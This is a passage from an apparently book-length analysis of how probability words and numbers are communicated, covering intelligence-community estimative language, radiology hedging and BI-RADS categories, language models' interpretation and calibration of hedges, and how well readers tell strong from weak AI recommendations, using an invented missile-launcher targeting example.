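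Kent also wanted to reserve "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted all this. One accused him of giving language "a bogus precision", and he gave up on printing the table in every estimate. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

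Kent's article opens with an officer describing aerial photographs. The officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, says it is "almost certainly" military, and adds that the enemy may lengthen the runway. The runway's length is close to a plain fact. Its military use is an inference, which Kent puts at about 90%. The third statement may concern something nobody knows, because the enemy may not have decided yet. The truck recommendation also mixes these kinds of statement. Sensors detected a truck at 14:13, the software infers that it is a launcher, and the driver may or may not be about to leave.

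### The seven bands of Directive 203

The current American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. An analyst who expresses a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms:

| Chance | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
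| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

These bands still seem to be in force. Two later amendments dealt with the office's ombuds and annual training and did not change the bands. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of the publicly known directives, shows no successor to Directive 203, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still includes it.

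The directive distinguishes likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from *confidence*. Confidence describes how good the basis for that estimate is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. A gambler can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, while a visitor to an unfamiliar town might give a candidate there the same chance of winning, but with low confidence. The directive prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

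That rule followed complaints from senior readers, according to a paper by the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff. The paper argues that the confusion continued, partly because the directive never defined high, moderate or low confidence, and partly because the same things affect both probability and confidence. An analyst with poor sources should have low confidence and should avoid extreme probabilities. The paper therefore calls it nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then express low confidence in that judgment.

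The invented recommendation breaks the directive's separation of confidence from likelihood with the phrase "with high confidence (0.91)", which describes the detector's recognition of the truck. The 0.91 is at best a likelihood, and it does not measure the sharpness of the image or the reliability of the signals report. However, the directive covers the intelligence agencies' analytic products, so it may not apply to a recommendation written by targeting software.

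Even the agencies' own staff may not follow the scale closely. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst writes that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used it. The article proposes four broader bands, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five points. This is slightly unfair because only the two outermost bands are that narrow, but the reported lack of use is more worrying. The DoD Inspector General (2023) also found that new analysts at three military intelligence centres and Cyber Command were not trained in the directive's standards during the pandemic.

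### Readers who have the key and ignore it

Readers may not apply published definitions of probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also expresses likelihoods in standard phrases. In a study by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, people read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and gave a number for each probability term. Their numbers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when they had access to those definitions.

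In a later summary of this work, Budescu (2016) reports that the public in every sample read the statements as closer to 50% than the authors intended. A reader who does this will underestimate a "very likely" danger and overestimate a "very unlikely" one.

Putting the numerical range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped readers more than a separate translation table. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one version or the other, and Budescu calls the in-sentence version highly beneficial. Software could easily add the ranges automatically. However, readers of climate reports have more time than a targeting staff, so the benefit may not carry over.

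Organisations also define the same words differently. "Very likely" begins at 90% for the IPCC but covers 80–95% in Directive 203. "Likely" can mean 66% to 100% for the IPCC but at most 80% in the directive. A language model may well have learned from both kinds of report. A designer who wants the directive's meanings therefore has to put them in the model's instructions, and should also print them on the screen.

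### What rounding to words costs

Words lose information even if every reader knows the key. Suppose one analyst estimates a 57% chance and another 79%. Both write "likely", and a reader who takes the middle of the band will assume 67.5% in both cases. Under the squared penalty described earlier for training models, stating $c$ when the true chance is $p$ adds this much to the lowest possible average penalty:

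$$\big[p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\big]-p(1-p)=(c-p)^2$$

For the 79% estimate, the extra penalty is about 0.013, on top of an unavoidable 0.166. The extra loss is small, and there would be none if analysts couldn't distinguish 57% from 79%.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether forecasters can make finer distinctions than verbal probability scales allow. They took nearly 900,000 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to match common verbal scales, including the intelligence agencies' own. Rounding consistently reduced accuracy, so the finer distinctions contained information. However, tournament forecasters learn how their questions turned out, while targeting staff often get no such feedback.

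This loss of precision matters most when the threshold for a decision falls inside the range a word covers. Under the invented penalties of the missile game described earlier, a player should fire whenever the chance of a missile is above about 23%. "Unlikely" covers 20–45%, so a player who reads that word does not know whether to fire.

### Whether words or numbers change decisions

Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or Numbers? Communicating Probability in Intelligence Analysis*, reviewed the research and recommended that intelligence agencies reconsider their reliance on words to express probability. They acknowledge that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that some readers misunderstand them, but they think training can reduce both problems, whereas the words are inherently vague.

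Writers may have their own reasons to resist using numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, cite research in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. Vague words also help a forecaster stay credible after a mistake, because a phrase like "may well" is hard to prove wrong.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information, contrary to the common worry that numbers make decision makers rash. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers increased overconfidence, particularly among those who were worst at estimating.

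In an experiment by Bodenberger and Thommes of Paderborn University, describing probabilities in words made people cautious. The 200 British participants each drew tickets from five lotteries in which a winning ticket paid £2. Their chance of winning was given in the IPCC's phrases to 149 of them and as a percentage to the other 51. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. The software compared that price with a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher, which gave participants a reason to name their true price.

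A ticket with a 75% chance of winning is worth £1.50 on average. Participants who saw "75%" asked for £1.54, and those who read "likely" asked for £1.40. The corresponding prices for the 50% ticket were £1.20 and £1.09. Neither raw difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Participants' readings of "likely" ranged from 25% to 100%, so misreading could explain the gap. To test this, the researchers compared the number group with only those participants who had understood a phrase roughly as intended, matching them on age and gender. The gap remained, at 23.5 pence for "likely" and 13.9 pence for "about as likely as not", and both differences were now significant. Bodenberger and Thommes suggest that people dislike being unsure what a phrase means, even when they have guessed its meaning correctly.

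This finding is somewhat fragile because the comparison for "likely" kept only 61 of the 149 people who had read it. The lower prices were not always less accurate. The 50% ticket was worth £1, and participants who read words priced it closer to that. A lottery ticket can only win or pay nothing, whereas a mistaken strike can kill people. The two experiments differ so much in participants, stakes and tasks that neither refutes the other. Format can evidently change decisions, but we can only guess which way "likely" rather than "75%" would push a commander.

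### How language models read probability words

A model in a targeting system reads probability words in the reports it retrieves and writes more of them in its answer. To study how models interpret such words, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability terms, ten times per term. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

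The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and put "even chance" almost exactly at 50. They took most other terms, including "likely" and "unlikely", to mean somewhat higher probabilities than people do. The shift may be larger for negative words, but the researchers consider the evidence only suggestive.

The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. People also disagree about this word more than about most others. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which it stood for anything between 17% and 89%. If an analyst writes "possible launcher" and means about one chance in five, a model that restates the report could easily turn this into an even chance.

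Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model matched words to numbers consistently. They gave the model a number and asked for a matching word, then gave it that word in a separate query and asked for a number. Large recent models mostly gave a number near the original, but a few models did no better than chance. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. Two Maven applications built on different models could therefore each interpret the same report consistently but differently from each other.

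These tests presented words without context. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and others, who found that models assign a higher probability to a probability word when it accompanies a statement they already rate as true. People do this too, but much less. In the truck case, a model that has processed a detector score of 0.91 might therefore interpret "possible launcher" in an analyst's report as stronger support than the analyst intended. Nobody seems to have tested this with sensor reports.

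### Whether a model's wording matches its confidence

The previous chapter's method of asking a question many times and counting the answers gives a rough measure of a model's internal confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used a version of it to check the wording of answers. For a single claim, the score is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

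where $C$ is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the claim and $D$ is how certain the wording sounds, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a model answers "launcher" in 11 of 20 runs. The flat sentence "The truck is a launcher" has $D = 1$ and $C = 0.55$, so it scores 0.55. "It is possible that the truck is a launcher" would score close to 1.

The researchers averaged these scores over equal ranges of confidence. On this scale, 1 is a perfect match, and a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Three small open models answering factual questions scored 0.52 or 0.53, so their wording showed almost nothing about their confidence. Instructing them to express uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59, and the hedges they added were mostly in the wrong places.

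Training worked better. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, hedged each one according to how well the others agreed with it, and trained the models on the hedged answers. The best version of each model scored between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

A high score here means only that the wording matches how consistently the model answers, so an answer the model calls "certain" can fit that consistency and still be wrong. The trained models can also give odd answers. When asked who directed a film, one replied that a particular man was unlikely to have directed it. In a targeting display, "It is unlikely that the truck is a launcher" would be useful, but an officer would still want to know what the truck probably is.

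Larger commercial models can have this problem too. Ulmer and colleagues tested five of them and found calibration errors of up to 44%. The models' hedges and emphatic words ranged from a very good guide to correctness to a misleading one, and some models sounded surer when they were wrong. The paper also describes a March 2025 test in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its answers, and never declined to answer. Newer models may do better, but their calibration is worth checking because readers tend to rely on confident answers.

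### The case for words, tested on the truck

One argument for using words is that they can direct attention to the chance that something is true, as "possible" does, or to the chance that it isn't, as "doubtful" does. Bodenberger and Thommes cite experiments in which people often treated even low percentages as affirmative. "A 17% chance that the truck is a launcher" may therefore make a commander think about launchers, even though the staff believe the truck probably isn't one. "It is doubtful that the truck is a launcher" conveys their view better.

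But "a launcher cannot be excluded" is also compatible with 17%, and pushes the reader the other way. The writer chooses the direction, and a model's wording may well follow the one that the officer's question suggests. The seriousness of the outcome also affects how readers interpret probability words. Ulmer and colleagues cite a study in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than to insomnia. "Possible missile launcher" may sound more probable than "possible crane lorry" for the same reason.

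The other argument is that a number can look more precise than the data justify. The 17% is based only on the detector score and the share of launchers on the road, and is equivalent to odds of about 0.206 to 1. To add another report, the staff multiply these odds by how many times more likely the report would be if the truck were a launcher than if it were not.

Nobody knows these multipliers exactly. Suppose the signals report multiplies the odds by something between 1, if the radio was probably in another vehicle, and 5. The crane arm in the image might multiply them by anything from 1/20 to 1/2, depending on how often crews disguise launchers. Treating the reports as independent, the lowest and highest odds are

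$$0.206 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{20} \approx 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.206 \times 5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.52$$

which are chances of about 1% and 34%. The defenders of words are right that a bare "17%" would hide this. But Directive 203's terms would hide it too, because the range extends from "almost no chance" through "very unlikely" to "unlikely", and the analyst has to pick one. Kent's unmodified "possible" would avoid claiming any odds, but it is also the word that readers interpret least consistently. "Between 1% and 34%" is more honest than any of these, so the argument about precision counts against single figures rather than against numbers.

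Putting a probability into words also doesn't correct a wrong figure. The invented recommendation calls the truck "very likely" a launcher, which is the directive's term for 91%, but if the probability is actually 17%, the correct term is "very unlikely".

Words do best at giving reasons for doubt. Neither 17% nor a range reveals that most of the uncertainty comes from a crane arm and a poorly located radio. A short text can include all of this:

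> The truck is probably not a launcher (1–34%). An image note from 14:05 describes a crane arm. A radio of a type launchers carry was transmitting within 10 km, but nobody has linked it to this truck. Locating the radio or getting a clearer image of the arm would change the estimate most.

This version is easier to challenge than a percentage alone. A commander who knows that local crews often fit dummy crane arms can discount that reason and raise the estimate.

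## Hedging in radiology reports

Radiologists also have to put likelihoods into words, and hospitals often find out later whether the words were right. A radiologist writes a short report on an ambiguous image, and one word in it can change what another doctor decides to do. According to Zewe's MIT news article, *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports*, a doctor who reads that pneumonia is "possible" may order a CT scan to check, while one who reads that it is "likely" may start antibiotics at once.

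Doctors call this kind of wording *hedging*, and it is common. Health Imaging, a trade news site, describes a count of uncertainty terms in 642,569 report conclusions by 171 radiologists. About a third of the conclusions contained at least one such term, most often "likely", and in chest reports the share was 55%.

For *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), Rabaey, Moon and colleagues collected hedges from 1,473 chest X-ray reports. The most common was "or", with 373 uses, ahead of "likely" with 239 and "may" with 215. A radiologist who writes "pneumonia or a partly collapsed lung" names the alternatives, which a faded map symbol cannot do.

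"Cannot be excluded" appeared 71 times, and it often tells the reader less. No scan can rule out every tiny clot in the lung, and the doctors who read the reports know this. The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016) argues that radiologists state this anyway partly to pass legal responsibility back to the doctor reading the report. The phrase can therefore describe a worrying scan or a nearly normal one.

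### How far doctors agree on the phrases

Hobby and colleagues (2000) asked 11 clinicians (three radiologists, three rheumatologists and five orthopaedic surgeons) to mark on a line the probability conveyed by each of 18 common expressions. The clinicians repeated the task on four occasions at least a week apart. Their answers for many expressions varied considerably between people and between one person's sessions. The answers were more consistent for some words, including "unlikely" and "probable".

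Slides from the American College of Radiology (ACR) summarise a 2003 survey by Khorasani and colleagues, in which radiologists and referring doctors agreed poorly when they ranked 12 common terms. The ACR also points out that anyone would struggle to rank 12 terms consistently, so the task itself may have caused some of the disagreement.

Shinagare and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, surveyed the radiologists at one teaching hospital, and 142 of 239 replied. For each of six levels of certainty, they picked the phrase they preferred. Even the most popular choices won only about half the votes or fewer:

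| Level of certainty | Most popular phrase | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Completely confident | consistent with | 45.1% |
| Very high | highly suggestive of | 46.5% |
| High | most likely | 31.0% |
| Intermediate | may represent | 50.7% |
| Low | unlikely | 47.2% |
| Very low | very unlikely | 40.1% |

Agreement among the radiologists was low, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.217, where 1 means everyone agrees and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. But the survey asked what they would write, not what they would understand, and radiologists who prefer different synonyms can still read each other's reports correctly.

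Readers outside medicine may misread "consistent with". In ordinary English it means only that the evidence does not contradict an idea, so a covered lorry is "consistent with" a launcher. Nearly half of these radiologists, however, used the phrase to mean complete certainty.

Surveys comparing radiologists with other doctors give mixed results. Whitehead, Forbess and Lee, in *Radiology Reports*, surveyed 33 radiologists and 67 non-radiologists. Most members of the two groups agreed on 26 of 36 items but not on the other ten, which included "suggestive of", "probable" and "normal". Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, asked radiologists and emergency physicians to match 18 phrases to approximate probabilities. According to Health Imaging, the groups had trouble with only one phrase, and the researchers concluded that ordinary professional language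 may work well enough.

But two groups can agree on average even when individuals disagree. *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer centre, found that radiologists gave "suggestive of" an average ranking of 7.8 and referring doctors gave it 7.59, although individual rankings of the terms varied widely. A patient's treatment depends on one doctor reading one radiologist's report, so the variation between individuals matters more than the averages.

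Doctors agree better on how to rank phrases by certainty. Rabaey and colleagues showed two radiologists and four other doctors 50 pairs of phrases and asked which one in each pair sounded more certain. Their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. A commander could likewise know that "probable" is stronger than "possible" without knowing whether either is strong enough to justify a strike.

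### Comparing the words with the results

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024), a paper by MIT researchers, compared the phrases radiologists use to express how likely a condition is with how often patients had it. The researchers treated each phrase as a range of probabilities, based on an earlier survey of radiologists, because a single number would lose information. In the paper's example, "exactly equal probability" and "maybe" can both mean about 50%, but "maybe" covers a much wider range.

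Radiologists tended to be overconfident when they used strong phrases such as "very likely" and underconfident when they used weak ones such as "possibly". They were also generally underconfident about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about infection, so one new definition of "likely" would not correct both. The researchers' method instead produces suggested replacement phrases for each condition, such as "likely present" for "present".

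Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, checked 983 CT reports from a Bangkok hospital against the patients' final diagnoses:

| Conclusion of the report | Reports | Patients with appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 479 | 0.8% |
| Indeterminate | 152 | 35.5% |
| Positive | 352 | 95.2% |

The radiologists' wording was therefore quite informative, but some of the doubt came from how they wrote rather than from the scans. Two other radiologists reread the 152 indeterminate reports without the images and decided that 33 of them meant "negative". Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. One of the reclassified reports described an appendix of borderline size and said that appendicitis "cannot be excluded".

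The researchers suggest that vague wording may have led to unnecessary operations, because surgeons operated on 61.3% of patients with indeterminate reports and 3.1% of those with negative ones. This evidence is weak. Both percentages use the categories assigned after the rereading, so the 61.3% describes patients whose reports were still indeterminate. Of those patients, 44.5% had appendicitis. Surgeons operated on 16 patients in the whole negative group, so vague wording can account for at most 16 operations among the 33 reclassified patients.

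The study classified "likely" as positive and "probable" as indeterminate, although the US intelligence directive treats the two words as synonyms.

### A short list of phrases with percentages

One remedy is to give radiologists fewer phrases and define each one. Panicek and Hricak, in *How sure are you, doctor?* (2016), describe a list that they developed in 2009:

| Phrase | Approximate certainty |
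|---|---|
| Consistent with | over 90% |
| Suspicious for, or probable | 75% |
| Possible | 50% |
| Less likely | 25% |
| Unlikely | under 10% |

Their reports include the list, so the referring doctor does not have to look it up or remember it. This should help, although the climate-report experiments described earlier suggest that putting a percentage in the sentence works better than providing a separate key.

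The definitions apply only where people have agreed to use them. "Unlikely" means under 10% on this list but 20–45% in the intelligence directive. "Possible" means 50% on the list, well above the average that people gave it in the studies described earlier.

There is modest evidence that radiologists adopt such scales. *Early Adoption of a Certainty Scale to Improve Diagnostic Certainty Communication* (2020) reports a trial of a similar scale with 12 volunteer radiologists. Over 22 weeks, recommended terms made up 85.8% of their certainty phrases, up from 80.0% in the same weeks a year earlier. The increase was statistically significant for eight radiologists. Three others had a small, non-significant increase, and one had a non-significant decrease.

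The volunteers were presumably more willing than most, and they already used the recommended terms four times out of five. The number of certainty phrases per report fell by about 19%, from 0.44 to 0.36, which may be because the volunteers hedged less or had easier cases. The trial measured which words they used, but not whether other doctors understood the reports better or treated patients differently.

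Referring doctors seem keener on standard phrases than the radiologists who write the reports. In the cancer-centre survey, 86% of referring doctors were receptive to a standard list, while 28% of radiologists were only partly receptive and another 4% disapproved.

### Breast-imaging categories with a next step

Breast radiologists also assign each finding a numbered category under a system called BI-RADS, which links each category to a range of cancer risk and a recommended next step. The review article *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?* confirms that the current manual, version 2025, kept the earlier risk ranges. The measured rates for category 4 below come from a meta-analysis of 18 articles and 2,556 lesions, cited in *Refining the assessment of BI-RADS 4 lesions on breast magnetic resonance imaging*. The category 5 figure comes from one large series cited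 in the review article.

| Category | Official chance of cancer | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4A, low suspicion | over 2%, up to 10% | 2.5–18.3% |
| 4B, moderate suspicion | over 10%, up to 50% | 23.5–57.1% |
| 4C, high suspicion | over 50%, under 95% | 58.0–95.2% |
| 5, highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | 81% |

The measured rates rise with the category, as they should, but they don't always stay within the official ranges. The review says that the 81% supports the category, although the category is defined as at least 95%. Results also vary between hospitals. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a series of 2,433 biopsies in which about 8.8% of 4A lesions were cancer, which is within the official range. *Correlation Between BI-RADS 4 Subcategories and Histopathological Outcomes in Mexican Women* reports 17.5% for 4A and 70.0% for 4B, both above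 their official ranges, but these rates come from only 40 and 30 lesions.

All three parts of category 4 call for a tissue sample. Category 3, with a risk of up to 2%, normally calls for another scan in six months. If 2% is the point at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile, the implied trade-off is

$$\frac{\text{harm of finding a cancer later}}{\text{harm of a needless biopsy}} = \frac{1-0.02}{0.02} = 49$$

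The system's 2% threshold allows up to 49 needless biopsies for each cancer found early. That is reasonable because a biopsy is a way to gather more information. The equivalent for the truck would be another sensor pass, so nobody should use the 2% threshold for a strike.

Two changes in the 2025 manual are relevant to designing advice for other people. ACR (2025) lists separate wordings for an incomplete assessment, depending on whether the radiologist needs more images or needs earlier ones for comparison, so the reader learns what is missing. The review also describes an "uncoupled" principle, which lets a radiologist set the category separately from the recommended action. Two patients in the same category can then receive different advice if their circumstances differ.

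BI-RADS also includes a regular audit, in which clinics compare the categories they assigned with later diagnoses. The new manual extends the basic audit to category 3, "probably benign", so clinics can see whether radiologists overuse it or miss cancers by assigning it.

### What standard formats improved

Vargas (2015), in *US perspective*, summarises earlier comparisons of structured reports, which have set fields, with free text. Radiologists and referring doctors gave structured reports on cancer CT scans higher satisfaction ratings. Most participants in a thyroid ultrasound study also preferred structured reports, and descriptions became more standardised. In a study of heart scans, radiologists agreed better on how many arteries had narrowed when software made them state which ones had. This result is the most useful here because it concerns the radiologists' conclusions, not only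 their preferences. None of these results shows that patients received better treatment.

Gains from the newest BI-RADS wording are also unproven. The review considers them a reasonable inference, but most of the evidence on agreement comes from the previous edition.

Fixed rules can discard a specialist's judgment. In the appendicitis study, the researchers also sorted the scans with a rule based on the appendix's width and three signs of inflammation. With a 7 mm cut-off, the rule classed 27.9% of patients as "possible" or "probable", while the radiologists had left 15.5% indeterminate. The researchers concluded that such rules should support radiologists, not replace them.

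But combining "possible" and "probable" into "indeterminate" makes the rule look less accurate than it was. Appendicitis was present in 19.4% of "possible" cases and 76.2% of "probable" ones. When the researchers put the cutoff between the two categories, the rule was correct for 90.2% of patients. The radiologists' original reports were correct for 92.4% when everything short of "positive" counted as negative.

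### Confidence in reports written by models

Language models now draft radiology reports too. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) had a small medical model describe chest X-rays and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. They scored each report by how well it matched the radiologist's. Before training, the model's confidence was off by an average of 64 percentage points, nearly always because it was too high.

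The researchers then trained only the confidence ratings, with a reward proportional to

$$s\log c + (1-s)\log(1-c)$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $s$ is the report's score, both from 0 to 1. Like the squared penalty described earlier, this gives the best average result when the confidence is accurate, but it punishes extreme overconfidence harder. For a completely wrong answer, raising the confidence from 90% to 99% doubles the logarithmic penalty, from 2.3 to 4.6, while the squared penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98.

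Training reduced the average error from 64 points to 11. The results were weaker when the model rated each sentence separately, which is what a doctor would need to find a particular mistake. The average error was still 24 points, and the reference reports supported only 64% of the 53 sentences to which the model gave full confidence. Three clinicians also rated 50 reports. The correlation between the confidence scores and the clinicians' average rating was only 0.27, although the researchers say the scores aligned well with the ratings.

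*UR²-MLLM* (2026) describes a report-writing model whose fully trained version relied on the most frequent hedges and used less common ones sparingly. When a model writes "likely" mainly because radiologists often do, readers learn little about the image from its choice of that word over "suspicious for".

Human reasoning is also an imperfect example for a model to copy. In *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of written clinical reasoning about chest X-rays, 23.0% of the reasoning was worded confidently but contradicted the original report, and 22.7% was hedged but matched it. The original reports may have contained errors, but a model trained to copy this style could learn hedges that are a poor guide to which findings are correct.

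### Where the comparison fails

Hospitals can calibrate a radiologist's wording because surgery, biopsies and later visits usually reveal what the patient had. This feedback is imperfect, and Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues had laboratory results for patients who had surgery but had to rely on the discharge diagnosis for the others. Targeting staff often have neither kind of confirmation.

Medicine also usually allows more time. A woman with a category 3 finding can return in six months, and a doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" can order another scan, while the captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes to decide.

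A radiology report has a named author, so the doctor who receives it can phone and ask what "cannot be excluded" meant. The radiologist can explain what was visible in the image and may remember being wrong about a similar one. Legal responsibility gives radiologists a reason to be careful, but also a reason to hedge defensively. A language model trained on their reports could reproduce the defensive phrases without bearing that responsibility.

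Finally, unlike a tumour, an enemy can change how its equipment looks once it learns which signs analysts rely on. If it learns that a crane arm makes a lorry look harmless, it can fit dummy arms to launchers. A judgement of "probably a lorry" that was right three times in four last month might then be right much less often this month. To notice the change, staff would need confirmed answers from recent cases involving the same enemy, which are the cases least likely to have them.

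## Telling strong recommendations from weak ones

At the Bangkok hospital, the wording of a radiologist's conclusion was a good guide to whether the patient had appendicitis. The main objection to a language model's written recommendations is that their wording may not reliably reflect how strong the evidence behind them is. If strong and weak recommendations are equally fluent, a commander loses a cue for telling them apart.

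Compare the earlier recommendation about the truck with this one, which is also invented:

> This truck is very likely a mobile launcher, and the commander should approve a strike now because waiting risks a launch. A drone has kept it in view for 20 minutes and filmed the crew raising a missile tube. Two radars confirm its position, and no report contradicts the identification.

Both recommendations open with the same sentence and sound equally confident, but one has far better support. A drone is watching its truck, while nobody has seen the other truck for 47 minutes. A commander who checks these facts can tell the recommendations apart, so the objection is a prediction that many readers will judge a recommendation by how well it reads.

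### Measuring discrimination

Psychologists measure discrimination with a number called *sensitivity*, or $d'$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of correct recommendations that readers accept, and $F$ is the share of wrong ones they accept. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 85% becomes 1.036 and 90% becomes 1.282. The formula assumes that each recommendation gives the reader an impression of strength, and that the reader accepts it if that impression passes some cutoff. $d'$ is the gap, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that correct and wrong recommendations make. A reader with a $d'$ of zero accepts correct and wrong recommendations equally often.

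Suppose two invented staffs each review 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct and 20 wrong:

| | Staff A | Staff B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 17 of 20 (85%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| $d'$ | 1.282 − 1.036 ≈ 0.25 | 1.036 − 0 ≈ 1.04 |

Staff A's review barely improves accuracy. Of the 89 recommendations it accepts, 81% are correct, compared with 80% if there were no review. Staff B accepts 78, of which 87% are correct. It accepts seven fewer incorrect recommendations than Staff A but also rejects four more correct ones.

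Counting right decisions would hide the difference. Staff A makes 75 right decisions and Staff B makes 78, but a clerk who approved everything would make 80. The clerk scores highest because this count treats a wrongful strike as no worse than a missed one. If a wrongful strike is $r$ times as bad as a missed one, the clerk's total harm is $20r$ and Staff B's is $10r + 12$. Staff B therefore does less harm than the clerk once $r$ exceeds 1.2, while Staff A does so only once $r$ exceeds about 2.7.

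Telling Staff A to be more sceptical would not make it as good as Staff B at distinguishing correct recommendations from wrong ones. If its officers raised their cutoff until they accepted only half of the wrong recommendations, their $d'$ would still be 0.25, and they would accept only about 60% of the correct ones. They would then accept ten wrong recommendations, as Staff B does, but reject 32 correct ones instead of 12.

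In many experiments, readers rate their confidence instead of accepting or refusing. Researchers then often report the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Under the same assumptions as before, Staff A's $d'$ corresponds to an AUC of 0.57 and Staff B's to 0.77.

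### Why a complete account persuades

A theory about jurors suggests one reason why prose might persuade people regardless of its merits. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that jurors organise trial evidence into a story, in which events cause one another and people act on intentions. Jurors then choose the verdict that best matches their story. Hutchins and colleagues drew on this *story model* for their account of story building by naval officers. Four principles govern which story people accept and how confident they feel about it:

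| Principle | What it asks | The weak truck recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the evidence does the story explain? | It mentions every report, including the contradicting image |
| Coherence | Do the parts fit together without gaps? | Camouflage removes the contradiction |
| Uniqueness | Does another story fit as well? | It never mentions a crane lorry |
| Goodness of fit | Does the story match one of the available decisions? | A launcher about to leave matches "strike now" |

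These principles are sensible, since a true account usually does explain the evidence and is coherent. Building the story also tests it, because an officer who cannot fit the crane arm into his account of a launcher has reason to doubt that account. A language model builds the story for him, and it could write an equally smooth one about a lorry. This argument extends a theory about stories that jurors construct for themselves, so it needs testing on people who receive a ready-made story.

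The reasons in a recommendation may also differ from what led the model to it. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes *plausible* explanations, which people find coherent, from *faithful* ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. Suppose a model calls the truck a launcher mainly because the officer's question did, but cites the signals report as its reason. The explanation would be plausible but not faithful, and an officer who confirmed that the report was real would have checked something that had little influence on the answer.

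### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, directly measured how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the answers were right only 50–63% of the time.

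Of these participants, 122 read explanations in the models' usual style. Their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, equivalent to a $d'$ of about 0.3 to 0.4 and only slightly better than Staff A. The models' own token probabilities, which participants never saw, had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, about as good as Staff B. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

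The other 179 participants read versions in which the researchers varied the length and the stated certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", in about nine words. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. At about 90 words, the weak truck recommendation falls within the range of the long explanations.

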